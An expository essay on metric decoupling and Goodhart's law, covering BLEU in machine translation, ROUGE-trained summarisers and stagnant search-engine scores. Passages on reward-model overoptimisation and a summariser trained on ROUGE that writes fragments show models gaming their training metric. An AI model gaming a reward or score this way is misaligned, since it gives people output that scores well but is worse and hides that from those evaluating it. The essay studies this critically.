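# How research communities notice and abandon metrics that their methods have learned to exploit

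## What a shared metric does for a field, and how it stops working

In research on computing systems, a metric is a rule that turns a system's outputs into a number so that researchers can compare systems. Speech-recognition researchers measure the share of words that a program transcribes correctly. Machine-translation researchers long relied on BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a program's translation shares with a human one. A metric together with a fixed set of tasks makes a benchmark, and a public ranking of systems by their benchmark scores is a leaderboard. The number stands in for a target quality, such as translation quality or user satisfaction, that people can judge directly only at some expense.

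Researchers in translation, search, recommendation, game-playing agents and AI coding have found cases where a score they relied on kept rising after the quality it was meant to measure had stopped improving. The fields differ in how researchers noticed the problem and how long they then took to abandon the score.

### Why a field wants one number

Before shared tests, each laboratory graded its own work. Orr and Kang (2024) describe in *AI as a Sport* how this changed in handwriting recognition. Around 1960, Highleyman and Kamentsky at Bell Labs had 50 people write out the alphabet and the ten digits, then put the 1,800 characters on punch cards. Bledsoe and Browning had recorded 78.4% accuracy for their own method, but it reached only 19.6% when Highleyman and Kamentsky reran it on the shared characters. Highleyman offered to mail the cards to anyone who would pay for copying and postage,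 though he warned that they were an incomplete and temporary standard.

The practice took its modern form in the late 1980s at DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. Speech recognition had a poor reputation with funders by then. In 1969 John Pierce, a Bell Labs executive, had likened its appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), which draws on interviews with participants, reports that Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget, proposed a contest in 1985. Every team would transcribe the same recordings, which none had heard before. The team with the most words right would win the grant, and all would have to share their methods. This scheme became known as the Common Task Framework. Sears's colleague Charles Wayne, whom Orr and Kang credit with the whole scheme, ran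 the first contest in 1987, between a system of hand-written rules from Carnegie Mellon University and a statistical model from the company BBN Technologies. The statistical model won narrowly that year and by a wide margin the next, when five more teams were invited.

Everyone involved knew that the metric was crude. It counted correct words and ignored meaning, so missing a "not" lowered the score as much as missing a "the". It still settled an argument that years of debate had not, probably because the difference between the two approaches was too large for the metric's faults to obscure.

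The arrangement also made comparison so easy that, according to Orr and Kang, laboratories began testing their own systems every hour on data they had set aside. Funders no longer had to take an engineer's word that a project was on course. Researchers had less freedom, though, and one complained that it was like being back in first grade. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*.

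### Decoupling, and the failures that resemble it

Decoupling means that a higher score no longer indicates higher target quality. It often results from exploitation, in which a method raises the score through features that count towards the metric but are not part of the target quality. Exploitation can be unintentional. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models tuned to score well on a second model that predicts human ratings, describes how this could happen with answer length. If good answers tend to be long because they are informative, the predictor may learn to treat length as a sign of quality. Developers who select for high predicted ratings would then get longer answers that are no better.

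Contamination, in which test items or their answers appear in a system's training data, also inflates scores. Orr and Kang mention a text collection commonly used to train language models that contained items from GLUE, a set of tests of English understanding. The metric itself may still be sound in such a case. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out three conditions that together let a benchmark score serve as an estimate of performance on new cases. The test data must be independent of the systems under test, the items must be independent draws from one population, and there must be enough of them. Contamination violates the first condition.

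A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score too close to the maximum for anyone to tell them apart. Freiesleben and Zezulka's example is MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits on which current methods reach about 99.87%. Those systems do read digits well, but their scores can barely improve.

Some metrics were never any good. Developers have advertised language models by their scores on professional and admission exams, including the law-school admission test, but Orr and Kang point out that people dispute whether that test predicts success even for human applicants. If a model's score was never related to its ability to do legal work, then optimisation did not spoil the metric.

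These failures are worth distinguishing because they need different remedies. New test items fix contamination, and harder items fix saturation. Neither does much about exploitation, because a trick that works on the old items will usually work on new ones scored the same way.

### Goodhart's law and its variants

Economists and social scientists described the general problem long before machine learning had leaderboards. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" once the authorities try to use it for control. The American psychologist Donald Campbell, whose version may be older, made a similar point about social indicators such as school test results. The more people use an indicator to make decisions, he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort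 the processes it is supposed to monitor. The best-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, in a 1997 article on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

These claims differ in strength. Goodhart's concerns a correlation, while Campbell adds that the people being measured change their behaviour for the worse. Strathern's sentence is too strong if taken literally, since DARPA made word accuracy a target and learned a good deal from it. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms that are conflated in the slogans.

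- **Regressional.** Anyone who selects for an imperfect measure also selects for its error. The example in *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of artificial agents, is a basketball team that drafts players on height alone.
- **Extremal.** Selection pushes into a range where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. A wind gauge that reads too low above its design limit gives no trouble until there is a gale.
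- **Causal.** Someone acts on the measure, or on something that feeds it, and the action breaks the link with the goal. A teacher who drills pupils in test-taking does this in a mild form, and one who alters the marks does it outright.
- **Adversarial.** Other people, with goals of their own, respond to the measure. In a story from colonial India, which may not be true, the authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras and residents began to breed them.

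A published reply, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional effect is not really what Goodhart meant. The second objection has some merit. Selection for error is an ordinary statistical effect that occurs without pressure on anyone, whereas the exploitation of a benchmark is mostly causal or adversarial. But the regressional effect is always present and is the easiest to work through with numbers.

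### Picking the best of 1,000 systems

Suppose that 1,000 systems compete on a benchmark. Each system's score is the sum of its true quality and a random error, which are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24, so the winning score averages about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6. Quality accounts for half of the variance in scores, so on average it accounts for half of the winning score, or about 2.3 points, and error accounts for the other 2.3. The system with the highest true quality has a quality of about 3.2 and probably did not win.

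This is tolerable because the winner is still much better than average, and a bigger contest would produce a better one. With a million entrants, the top score would be about 6.9 and the winner's expected quality about 3.4. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, use the word "benign" for this pattern, in which quality keeps rising under selection even as the score becomes less informative about it. The correlation between score and quality is 0.71 over all 1,000 systems but only about 0.30 within the top 1%, so the ranking is least informative at the top of the leaderboard, where readers look most closely.

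Suppose the field then matures. Weak methods disappear, everyone copies the good ones, and the standard deviation of quality shrinks to 0.1 while that of the error stays the same. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives the correlation between score and quality as 1/√(1 + ε²), where ε is the spread of the error divided by the spread of quality. As ε rises from 1 to 10, the correlation falls from 0.71 to 0.10. The winner still scores about 3.3, but its expected quality is 0.03, while the best system in the contest has a quality of 0.32. Nobody has cheated and the metric is no worse than before, but the large differences in quality that it could detect are gone.

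*Position* (2026) argues that machine-learning research should be judged by its ideas. According to the paper, changing the random seed (the arbitrary number that starts a training run) can alter results by more than the gains that authors report.

Luck of this kind is easy to expose. Scott Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), the source of the four variants, recommends selecting with one measure and then estimating true quality with a second whose error is independent of the first's. In the contest with equal spreads, a second measurement of the winner would average 2.3 instead of 4.6, and the drop would show how much of the first score was luck.

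### When methods raise the error directly

So far we have assumed that teams can't influence the error. A team that can push it upwards has an easier way to win than building a better system.

Suppose that, with the same 1,000 systems and equal spreads, ten teams discover a feature that adds 6 points to the error and nothing to quality. One of the ten will almost certainly win, with a score of about 8.2. Its expected quality is about 1.1, less than half that of the earlier winner, because it is in effect the best of ten systems rather than of 1,000. If the feature also lowers quality by a point, perhaps because the developers spent their time on it, the winner's score is about 7.2 and its expected quality about 0.1, only slightly better than that of a system drawn at random.

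Suppose the other teams then copy the version of the trick that doesn't lower quality. Once all 1,000 systems use it, the ranking is as accurate as it was before the trick, and the winner's expected quality is again 2.3. But its score is now 10.6, so the leaderboard's history shows a gain of 6 points even though quality hasn't improved. Exploitation can therefore mislead a field about which system is better or about whether it is making progress, and the second error can last longer than the first.

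Garrabrant's remedy needs more care here. If researchers score the winner again with the same metric on fresh items, it keeps the 6 points, because the trick works on those items too. The second measure must be one that the trick does not raise. Such a measure is often hard to pick in advance, because researchers may not have identified the trick yet.

The problem gets worse when a metric's errors don't follow a bell curve. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if very large errors are common enough relative to very high quality, higher scores among the top scorers go with lower quality. An extreme score is then more likely to come from an extreme error than from an excellent system. By their rough rule for such errors, a metric with a 0.9 correlation with quality becomes risky for choosing anything narrower than about the top half of candidates, and choosing the top 1% safely would require a correlation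 of 0.99995. Real benchmarks may not have errors of this shape, but a bug that makes a scoring script award full marks could produce them.

Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption that error and quality are independent. In one of their cases, large errors tend to go with low quality, as they might if teams with weak systems have the most reason to look for a trick. As competition increases, expected quality falls towards zero, the lowest value possible in their model, whereas in the benign case it rose. With one choice of parameters, doubling the score that a system must beat cuts its expected quality to a quarter.

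### Dating an abandonment

Three dates let us compare how fast different fields give up a failed metric. The first demonstration is the earliest published proof that the metric has failed. The official revision is when the people in charge, such as the organisers of a shared contest or the maintainers of a benchmark, change their rules or advice. Disuse is when researchers stop routinely reporting the score.

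The time between demonstration and revision depends on how quickly a few people accept the evidence, while the time between revision and disuse depends on everyone else in the field. They have a reason to keep using the old benchmark because, as Orr and Kang observe, the field expects anyone who announces an advance to report the same benchmarks as the previous leaders did. Disuse also has no exact date, so dating it requires counting how many new papers still report the score and deciding how few count as disuse. Disuse can even come before revision, since researchers can gradually stop using a benchmark that no one has officially withdrawn.

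None of the three shows when the decoupling began. Finding that out usually requires reanalyzing old results, which is possible only if someone kept the outputs.

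## Comparing scores with human judgement: machine translation and summarisation

The most direct way to check a metric is to have people judge the outputs it has scored. Machine translation has a long record of such checks because the organisers of its yearly contests collect both human ratings and automatic scores. Much of that record concerns BLEU, which Kishore Papineni and three colleagues introduced in 2002 as a quick way for developers to separate good ideas from bad ones. Researchers trusted BLEU mainly because its ranking of five Chinese-to-English systems had correlated with human judges' ranking.

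### The BLEU formula

BLEU compares a system's output with one or more human translations, called references. It counts matching n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each n from one to four, the precision pₙ is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in a reference. Clipping limits the matches for each n-gram to the most times it occurs in any one reference. For example, if the output is "the" six times and the only reference is "the cat sat on the mat", two of the six words count as matches.

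The score is the geometric mean of the four precisions, multiplied by a brevity penalty BP:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The brevity penalty (BP) equals 1 if the output is longer than the reference. Otherwise it is e^(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the output. Without it, short outputs would score too high. Every word and word pair in "the cat sat" matches the reference, but because the output is half the reference's length, the penalty reduces its score to e^(−1), or 37%, of what it would otherwise be.

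A version that stops at two-word matches shows the main weakness. In the output "the mat sat on the cat", all six words match, so p₁ is 1. Four of the five word pairs match (only "mat sat" does not), so p₂ is 0.8. The lengths are equal, so the score is √(1 × 0.8) = 0.89. The output "a cat was sitting on the mat" means nearly the same as the reference, but only four of its seven words and two of its six pairs match, so it scores √(4/7 × 2/6) = 0.44, about half the score of the nonsensical first output.

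With the full formula both outputs score zero, because neither shares a run of four words with the reference. For this reason researchers add up the matches over a whole test set, often a thousand sentences or more, before they calculate the precisions. This evens out chance differences in wording, but it doesn't help a system whose wording consistently differs from the references. Researchers usually multiply the BLEU score by 100, so one BLEU point is 0.01 on the original scale.

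### Two systems that BLEU misjudged

In *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (2006), Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn showed how little BLEU constrains word order. They took an output of 18 words and punctuation marks about a man boarding a plane to Miami, and cut it wherever two neighbouring words did not appear side by side in any reference translation. The eight resulting pieces can be put in any of 8! = 40,320 orders without losing a match, including one that begins "which will he was, when taken". For some sentences from one of the leading systems at the time, there were more than 10⁷³ such orders.

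No real system shuffles its output, so the three also looked for failures in practice. They found one in the 2005 Arabic-to-English contest run by NIST, the US standards agency. The entry that human judges ranked first came sixth out of seven by BLEU. Its makers had asked English speakers to choose among machine translations of each Arabic phrase and then edit the result. Where a reference had "would boycott" and "meddling", this entry had "will not attend" and "interfering", and BLEU gave it no credit for either.

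The other six entries were all statistical systems of the same type, trained on the same texts, and most of their makers had tuned them to maximise BLEU. Among those six, BLEU accounted for 87% of the variance in the judges' ratings of how much meaning each translation kept. Including the seventh entry lowered that figure to 14%.

The first counterexample could be dismissed because people had helped the winning entry. In the second, Callison-Burch and colleagues compared three fully automatic systems translating from French to English. Systran used hand-written rules. The other two were statistical systems, one trained on all of the European Parliament proceedings and the other on 1/64 of them. That fraction was chosen to put the smaller system's BLEU score just above Systran's, so Systran had the lowest score of the three. Three judges then rated 300 sentences from each system, and their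 ratings showed that BLEU had vastly underestimated Systran.

The test sentences came from the same parliamentary proceedings as the statistical systems' training data, so those systems had learned the references' phrasing and Systran had not. This may explain the gap in BLEU scores, but the gap still counts against the metric, because the judges rated translations of the same sentences.

Mistakes of this kind can also lead researchers to dismiss good work. Several teams had tried to improve translation by analysing grammar or identifying the intended sense of ambiguous words, and had reported failure because BLEU did not rise. Callison-Burch and colleagues suggested re-evaluating that work with human judges.

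### A review of 284 correlations

Two counterexamples don't show how often BLEU fails. Reiter's 2018 paper *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluation from 34 papers, found through a predefined search of the field's main archive. Reiter took both the method and the standard of proof from medicine, where doctors may judge an AIDS drug by its effect on the amount of virus in the blood only if earlier studies have shown that this predicts how long and how well patients live. He adapted his thresholds from a German agency that assesses medical treatments, counting correlations of at least 0.85 as high and those from 0.70 up to 0.85 as medium.

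Most correlations between metric scores and human judgements were medium or high when researchers compared whole translation systems. They were poor for individual texts and for programs that generate text for purposes other than translation.

BLEU's correlation with human judgement was erratic even for whole translation systems. The yearly Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) published correlations for English–German and German–English news translation in each of ten years. For English to German, the correlation was −0.43 in 2009, 0.83 in 2013 and 0.22 in 2014. Only six of the 20 figures reached 0.70, all from 2013 or later. Past agreement is the only evidence that BLEU will work in a new study, so this inconsistency is a problem for anyone who wants to rely on it.

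*Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) offers a possible explanation for the weak early figures. Until about 2012 the contest included strong rule-based systems, which tended to get low BLEU scores, as Systran had. By 2016 few of them were left, and statistical systems had mostly overtaken them. BLEU's record may have improved partly because the strong systems that it scored too low had dropped out.

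Reiter also noticed that none of the 34 papers compared BLEU with the experience of real users. Only one compared systems' scores with how well people performed a task using the output, and every correlation in it was low or negative.

### How outliers inflate a correlation

WMT has also run a contest for metrics since 2007, ranking them by their correlation with human ratings. In 2019 the organisers, Qingsong Ma and three colleagues, reported that the leading metrics' correlations were typically very high when all the systems for a language pair were included. But for seven of the 18 language pairs, the correlations fell as the organisers narrowed the comparison to the best systems, and were close to zero or even negative when only four systems were left.

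Mathur and colleagues tested whether the metrics had stopped working on good translations by sliding a window of four or eight systems along the ranking from worst to best, which kept the number of systems the same. The correlation between metric scores and human ratings showed no consistent trend as quality rose. For German to English, BLEU correlated perfectly with the human ratings for the systems in second to fifth place, but had a correlation of −1 for the top four. Those two groups have three systems in common, so most of the difference must come from using such small samples.

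Any imperfect metric should also correlate somewhat less with human judgement among the best systems, as in the earlier example with 1,000 systems. A weak correlation there shows that the metric can't rank those systems, but not that anyone has exploited it.

The high correlations turned out to be less trustworthy than the low ones, because a single outlier can produce a high correlation. Suppose 20 systems have metric scores that are unrelated to their human ratings, and a terrible 21st system is ten standard deviations below the others' average on both. The correlation over all 21 is about 0.83, although the metric can only distinguish the terrible system from the rest.

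To find such outliers, Mathur and colleagues took each system's distance from the median human rating and divided it by 1.483 times the median of those distances. They removed any system that scored above 2.5. Medians suit this purpose because, unlike a mean and standard deviation, they barely move when one system is very bad. For English to German, removing two of 22 systems cut BLEU's correlation with human ratings from 0.97 to 0.81. The correlation fell from 0.92 to 0.42 for another implementation of BLEU, and from 0.92 to −0.01 for YiSi-2, which compares the output with the source text and uses no reference. For English to Kazakh, removing outliers cut BLEU's correlation from 0.85 to 0.58.

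Outliers can also lower a metric's correlation with human judgement. For Gujarati to English, most metrics scored the outlying system too high, and removing it raised BLEU's correlation from 0.83 to 0.97. In the NIST contest, too, a single unusual entry had hidden a strong correlation among the rest. A correlation therefore depends as much on the choice of systems as on the metric, and readers can't interpret it unless the paper shows the individual systems.

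Researchers usually want to know whether a new system beats an old one, not how 20 systems rank, so Mathur and colleagues compared 1,362 pairs of systems across all languages. When two systems' BLEU scores did not differ significantly, people judged one to be better in half the cases. When the scores differed significantly, by up to three points, people saw no significant difference in more than half the cases. Even when scores differed by three to five points, about a quarter of the pairs were of similar quality. Most papers at the time reported gains of one or two points, which corresponded to real improvements only about half the time.

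A second automatic metric would have missed many of these errors. For each of the five metrics compared, the other four shared more than half of its wrong decisions. Garrabrant's remedy for lucky scores is to use a second measure with independent errors, but this works poorly when all the measures compare words or meanings with the same reference.

### Better translations with lower scores

A later experiment at Google produced translations that professionals preferred even though their BLEU scores were far lower. Translation programs usually use a procedure called beam search to find a sentence close to the most probable one under their model. In *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021) instead drew 1,000 candidate translations of each sentence from the model at random. They used a metric to score each candidate against all the others and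 kept the one with the highest average. They tried this with several metrics, including BLEU and BLEURT, a model trained to predict human ratings of translations.

Professional translators then marked the errors in each version. A major error counted as 5 points, a minor error 1 point and a minor punctuation error 0.1 points, so lower scores are better. The average error scores per sentence for English to German were as follows.

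| Translation | BLEU | Error score |
|---|---|---|
| By a human translator | 31.5 | 0.388 |
| Beam search | 34.3 | 2.030 |
| Candidate chosen by BLEU | 34.7 | 1.855 |
| Candidate chosen by BLEURT, earlier version | 29.2 | 1.571 |
| Candidate chosen by BLEURT, later version | 25.4 | 1.661 |

From English to German, using the later version of BLEURT lowered BLEU by 8.9 points and the error score by 18% compared with beam search. Major errors from words that didn't suit the context fell from 151 to 98. The human translation also had a lower BLEU score than beam search, although its error score was less than a fifth as high. From German to English, BLEU fell by 4.7 points and the error score improved slightly, but not significantly in statistical terms.

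Word choice seems to explain this. Beam search favours common, literal wording, and common wording is most likely to match a reference. For a German sentence that described an outbreak as having come "mit Ansage", beam search produced "with announcement", while two human translators wrote "predictably" and "on cue". Any one reference omits most of the good alternatives, so a system that starts to write more like a human translator matches it less often.

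However, a fall in BLEU can also accompany worse translations. When Freitag and colleagues repeated the procedure with a smaller and weaker translation model, BLEU fell by a similar amount, from 32.2 to 21.8, but professional translators' ratings also fell, from 4.31 to 3.55 on a scale from 0 to 6. BLEU alone therefore couldn't distinguish the improvement in the first case from the decline in the second. BLEURT rose slightly in the second case, so it also failed to reflect the decline.

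By then several researchers, including Mathur and colleagues in 2020, had called for the field to drop BLEU. The organisers of WMT's metrics contest joined them in 2022, 16 years after the first counterexamples, when *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task* (Freitag, Rei and colleagues, 2022) carried the subtitle "Stop Using BLEU". Mathur was a co-author and one of two BLEU critics now helping to run the contest.

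The organisers based it on new ratings by experts, who marked errors in translations of news, social media, e-commerce and chat. The ratings covered English to German, English to Russian and Chinese to English. BLEU and two other metrics that count overlapping words or characters correlated poorly with the experts' ratings, while learned metrics did better and remained reliable across the four kinds of text. The organisers had also added five translations made by selecting or rescoring candidates, much as in the 2021 experiment. These probably made BLEU's results worse. But a metric has to cope with whatever methods developers adopt next, and a test without such translations would not have revealed the problem.

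### Summaries trained to score well on ROUGE

In these translation experiments, the metric mostly scored good translations too low. Research on summarisation shows what happens when a model is trained to maximise a similar metric.

In 2004 Lin, in *ROUGE*, adapted BLEU's approach to summaries. Even a simple human evaluation at the field's annual contest took more than 3,000 hours, and he wanted something cheaper. ROUGE-N measures recall where BLEU measures precision:

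ROUGE-N = (n-grams in the references that also occur in the summary) / (all n-grams in the references)

Another version, ROUGE-L, uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has L words, the reference has m words and the summary has n words, then recall is L/m, precision is L/n, and ROUGE-L combines the two. Lin's example shows why he wanted more than one version. Against the reference "police killed the gunman", the sentences "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each match one word pair out of three, so they get the same ROUGE-2 score. Their ROUGE-L scores are 0.75 and 0.5, though 0.5 is still high for a sentence that reverses who killed whom.

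A summarisation model normally learns by predicting, word by word, what a human summariser wrote. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a model this way on news articles, then trained it further by reinforcement learning. The model wrote whole summaries, and this training made those with higher ROUGE-L scores more likely. The researchers also trained a third version on a weighted sum of the two objectives. Human evaluators, five per summary, then rated the models' summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10 without knowing which model had written which.

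| Training objective | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L only | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained only on ROUGE-L had the best score but the worst summaries. Its summary of a report on a Formula One race begins well, then breaks into fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." That summary scored 50.00, while the word-prediction model's more coherent version scored 41.58. The fragments contain words that a reference is likely to include, and ROUGE doesn't measure whether they form sentences. Rewarding ROUGE-2 instead produced summaries that nearly always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly.

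Here, unlike in most of the translation cases, exploitation is clearly the cause. After further training on the metric, the same model scored nearly three points higher, but its readability rating fell by more than a third. Paulus and colleagues concluded that ROUGE should not be the only target in training. The paper's abstract gives 41.16 as the model's score and then reports that people found its summaries better, but that score came from the version trained on ROUGE-L alone, while the human evaluators preferred the version trained on both objectives.

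Other researchers addressed part of the problem. *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) left the ROUGE-only model out of its comparison because of the model's poor readability. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) kept ROUGE as one of its rewards but added word prediction to the training to keep the summaries readable. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) identified the underlying problem, which is that ROUGE's flaws probably matter more when it is both the reward and the test. Adding word prediction to the training restrains the model, but its ROUGE score still doesn't measure readability.

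Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, measured how well ROUGE agreed with human judgement as summaries improved. They paid people to choose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. On pairs from models trained by word prediction, ROUGE gave a higher score to the summary people preferred about 57% of the time. On pairs from better models, trained on human preferences, agreement dropped to about 50%, which is chance level.

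ROUGE did not detect differences in quality between the better models' summaries, although they were detectable. A reward model (a model trained to predict the labellers' choices) still agreed with the labellers 62% of the time on these summaries. As in the earlier close contests, the summaries may have been harder to tell apart, but that doesn't fully explain ROUGE's failure.

Stiennon and colleagues also optimised ROUGE in a simpler way than Paulus had, by drawing several summaries from a model and keeping the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, labellers' opinion of the selected summaries peaked early and at a low level. When the reward model was used to select summaries instead, their opinion peaked later and substantially higher. But when the team trained a model hard enough against an earlier reward model, the reward model's predicted ratings became negatively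 correlated with people's preferences.

Their labellers exposed another fault in the reference summaries. On the news articles that Paulus had used, they preferred the first three sentences of the article to the reference summary. A perfect ROUGE score on that benchmark would mean copying summaries that the labellers liked less than the articles' opening sentences.

### Running a comparison with human judges

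Testing a metric this way first requires deciding whose judgement counts. Crowd workers are cheap, but Freitag and colleagues hired professional translators for their 2021 experiment because earlier work had found their error marking more reliable than crowd workers' ratings. The judges' training also matters. Labellers in a project before Stiennon's had given high marks to summaries that the researchers thought poor, so Stiennon's team gave its labellers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept checking their choices. These labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%). Researchers should report such agreement rates alongside any result, because a metric that agrees with people 70% of the time is doing very well if people agree with each other only 73% of the time.

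Raters should not know which system produced an output, and they should see the source text if they can read it. A rater who sees only a reference may come to prefer its wording, which is the bias under investigation. Raters also have their own biases. Stiennon's best model wrote longer summaries than the model trained by word prediction, and length explained about a third of the difference in raters' preference. The team had to compare summaries of equal length to show that the rest of the difference was real.

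The choice of systems matters as much as the choice of raters. If every system comes from the same family, a metric can look sound until somebody builds a different kind. BLEU looked sound among the six NIST entries, which were all similar. The test set should include at least one strong system that works differently and that nobody has tuned to the metric. A second human translation is also useful if someone checks it. In Freitag's German-to-English test, the human version contained critical errors, and the translators rated it below every machine translation. The most revealing entry may be one deliberately optimised for the metric, because it shows what other teams will find once they try harder.

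The main comparison should then be among the strongest systems, because researchers choose between these when they claim an advance, and any team that has found a way to exploit the metric is likely to be among the top scorers. Weak systems mostly add outliers that raise the correlation. However, a correlation over four or five close competitors is nearly worthless, as the German-to-English example showed. It is better to take the systems in pairs, establish which one people prefer, and count how often the metric gives the same ranking. Testing a second predictor, such as Stiennon's reward model, on the same pairs helps show whether the metric has failed or the systems are too similar to rank reliably.

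If people prefer one system's output to another's 55% of the time, an experiment needs about 780 independent judgements to have an 80% chance of detecting the preference at the usual 5% significance level. If they prefer it 52% of the time, the experiment needs about 4,900. As a field's systems improve, they tend to become closer in quality, so checking the metric takes more judgements and costs more. Researchers are therefore more tempted to skip the check just as the metric becomes less reliable.

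### Is BLEU still useful during development?

A defender of BLEU could accept almost all of this and reply that its inventors designed it for a more modest purpose, to help developers who change a system several times a day and can't hire translators each time. Callison-Burch and colleagues themselves approved of BLEU for tracking broad changes to a single system and for comparing systems of the same type. Reiter accepted it for diagnosis during development but not as the main evidence in a published paper. Even in the year of the WMT advice, Marie (2022) argued in *An Automatic Evaluation of the WMT22 General* that BLEU, the character-matching metric chrF and the learned metric COMET could make up for one another's limits in accuracy and ease of interpretation.

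The reply is reasonable, but the 2021 experiment weakens it. Freitag and colleagues changed only how one trained model chose its output, rather than comparing rival systems. This is an ordinary development decision, and a developer who relied on BLEU would have seen a loss of 8.9 points and rejected the improvement.

A simple way to spot this danger is to use BLEU to measure how much a system's new output overlaps with its old output. The translations chosen by BLEU had an overlap of 77 with those from beam search, so their wording was similar. For the later version of BLEURT, the overlap was only 40. When a change alters the wording that much, the difference in BLEU may reflect the new style more than the quality, and a person needs to read the translations.

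Small differences in BLEU can mislead even when overlap is high. Candidates chosen by a metric called YiSi-1 had an overlap of 72 with beam search and almost the same BLEU score, 34.2 against 34.3, but their error score was 20% higher. BLEU remains useful mainly for detecting faults, because a sudden large drop after a routine change often means that something has broken, and checking for one takes little effort.

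## Adding up the claimed gains and judging the results again: search engines

Translation researchers had to pay people to read translations before they could show that BLEU had failed. Search researchers found a problem in their own field more cheaply, by comparing published scores. If papers keep reporting better ways to rank documents, the best published scores on a given test should rise over the years. In 2009, a group at the University of Melbourne looked for such a rise over the previous decade and found none.

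### How search researchers score a ranking

Most of the scores came from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an evaluation that NIST has run every year since 1992. The organisers give all teams the same documents and the same topics, which describe what someone wants to find. For each topic, a team's system returns a ranked list of documents. Researchers call this task ad hoc retrieval.

Nobody can read hundreds of thousands of documents for every topic, so TREC uses pooling. The organisers merge the top documents from every team's list into a pool, and assessors judge whether each one is relevant. Scoring programs usually treat any document outside the pool as irrelevant. The judgements remain available after the contest, so researchers can test new methods on the same topics for years without hiring new assessors.

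The usual metric is average precision (AP). Precision at a given rank is the share of documents down to that rank that are relevant. To get AP, researchers take the precision at the rank of each relevant document, add these up, and divide by R, the number of documents known to be relevant:

AP = (1/R) × (sum of the precisions at the ranks of the relevant documents)

Relevant documents that the system misses add nothing to the sum. A simpler metric, reciprocal rank, is 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant document. Researchers average both metrics over all topics.

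Suppose a topic has three known relevant documents, and a system ranks them first, third and sixth. The precisions are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, so AP is 0.72, and the reciprocal rank is 1. A newer system then finds a better document that no earlier system had retrieved, and puts it at the top. The other three slip to second, fourth and seventh, so AP falls to 0.48 and the reciprocal rank falls to 0.5. If an assessor had judged the new document relevant, AP would have risen to 0.83. Pooling is therefore safe only while new systems retrieve mostly the same documents as the systems that filled the pool.

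### A decade of gains without a trend

The Melbourne survey appeared in full as Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009), *Improvements that don't add up*, and in a short workshop version, *Relative Significance is Insufficient*. The workshop version covers 108 papers from two leading conferences, published between 1998 and 2008, that reported scores on TREC collections. The surveyors had co-written four of them. For each paper, they recorded the scores of the new method and of the baseline (the older or simpler method used for comparison). They plotted each pair of scores by year of publication rather than adding up the gains, because both scores would rise over the years if the gains built on one another.

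On most collections, the paired baseline and improved scores didn't rise over time. Many results published in 2008 were below the median score of the teams that entered TREC a decade earlier. Only three papers reported any score above that of the best automatic TREC entry for the same collection. Terrier, a free search program, scored 0.248 on the 1998 collection, higher than all but four of the results published since its release in 2005.

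Many papers can report real, statistically significant gains without producing an upward trend if they all start from the same baseline. Suppose that ten papers each start from a baseline with an AP of 0.20 and raise it by 10%. All ten reach 0.22, so the field's best score is also 0.22. If each had instead improved on the previous paper's result by 10%, the tenth would have reached 0.52. Researchers could miss this lack of progress because they rarely tested on the same collection. The 108 papers used 83 different collections, mostly subsets or combinations of 11 original ones.

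The best TREC entry is a harsh standard, since the winner of a large contest has usually been lucky as well as good. Armstrong and colleagues replied that later researchers had years of hindsight that the original entrants lacked. The comparisons with the median entry and with Terrier don't depend on a lucky winner. In *Has Adhoc Retrieval Improved Since 1994?*, the group also ran five public search systems, in 17 configurations, on nine TREC collections from 1994 to 2005, so that entries from contests with different topics could be compared against the same systems. Neither the median entries nor the best ones had improved overall.

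Average precision still tracked search quality in this case. It showed no progress, probably because there had been little, and the appearance of progress came from the choice of baselines. The same charts showed steady improvement on one task, finding the key web pages on a broad topic, so the method could detect progress where it existed.

Later readers often cited the survey as proof that search had not improved at all. *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines* (Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues, 2016) found that the survey's charts were easy to misread because they mixed searches that used only a topic's short title with searches that used its full description. The record score usually came from full descriptions. Among title-only searches, researchers had beaten the TREC record more than once on every collection, and on two collections most published results beat it. However, Kharazmi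 and colleagues confirmed that many papers had used weak baselines.

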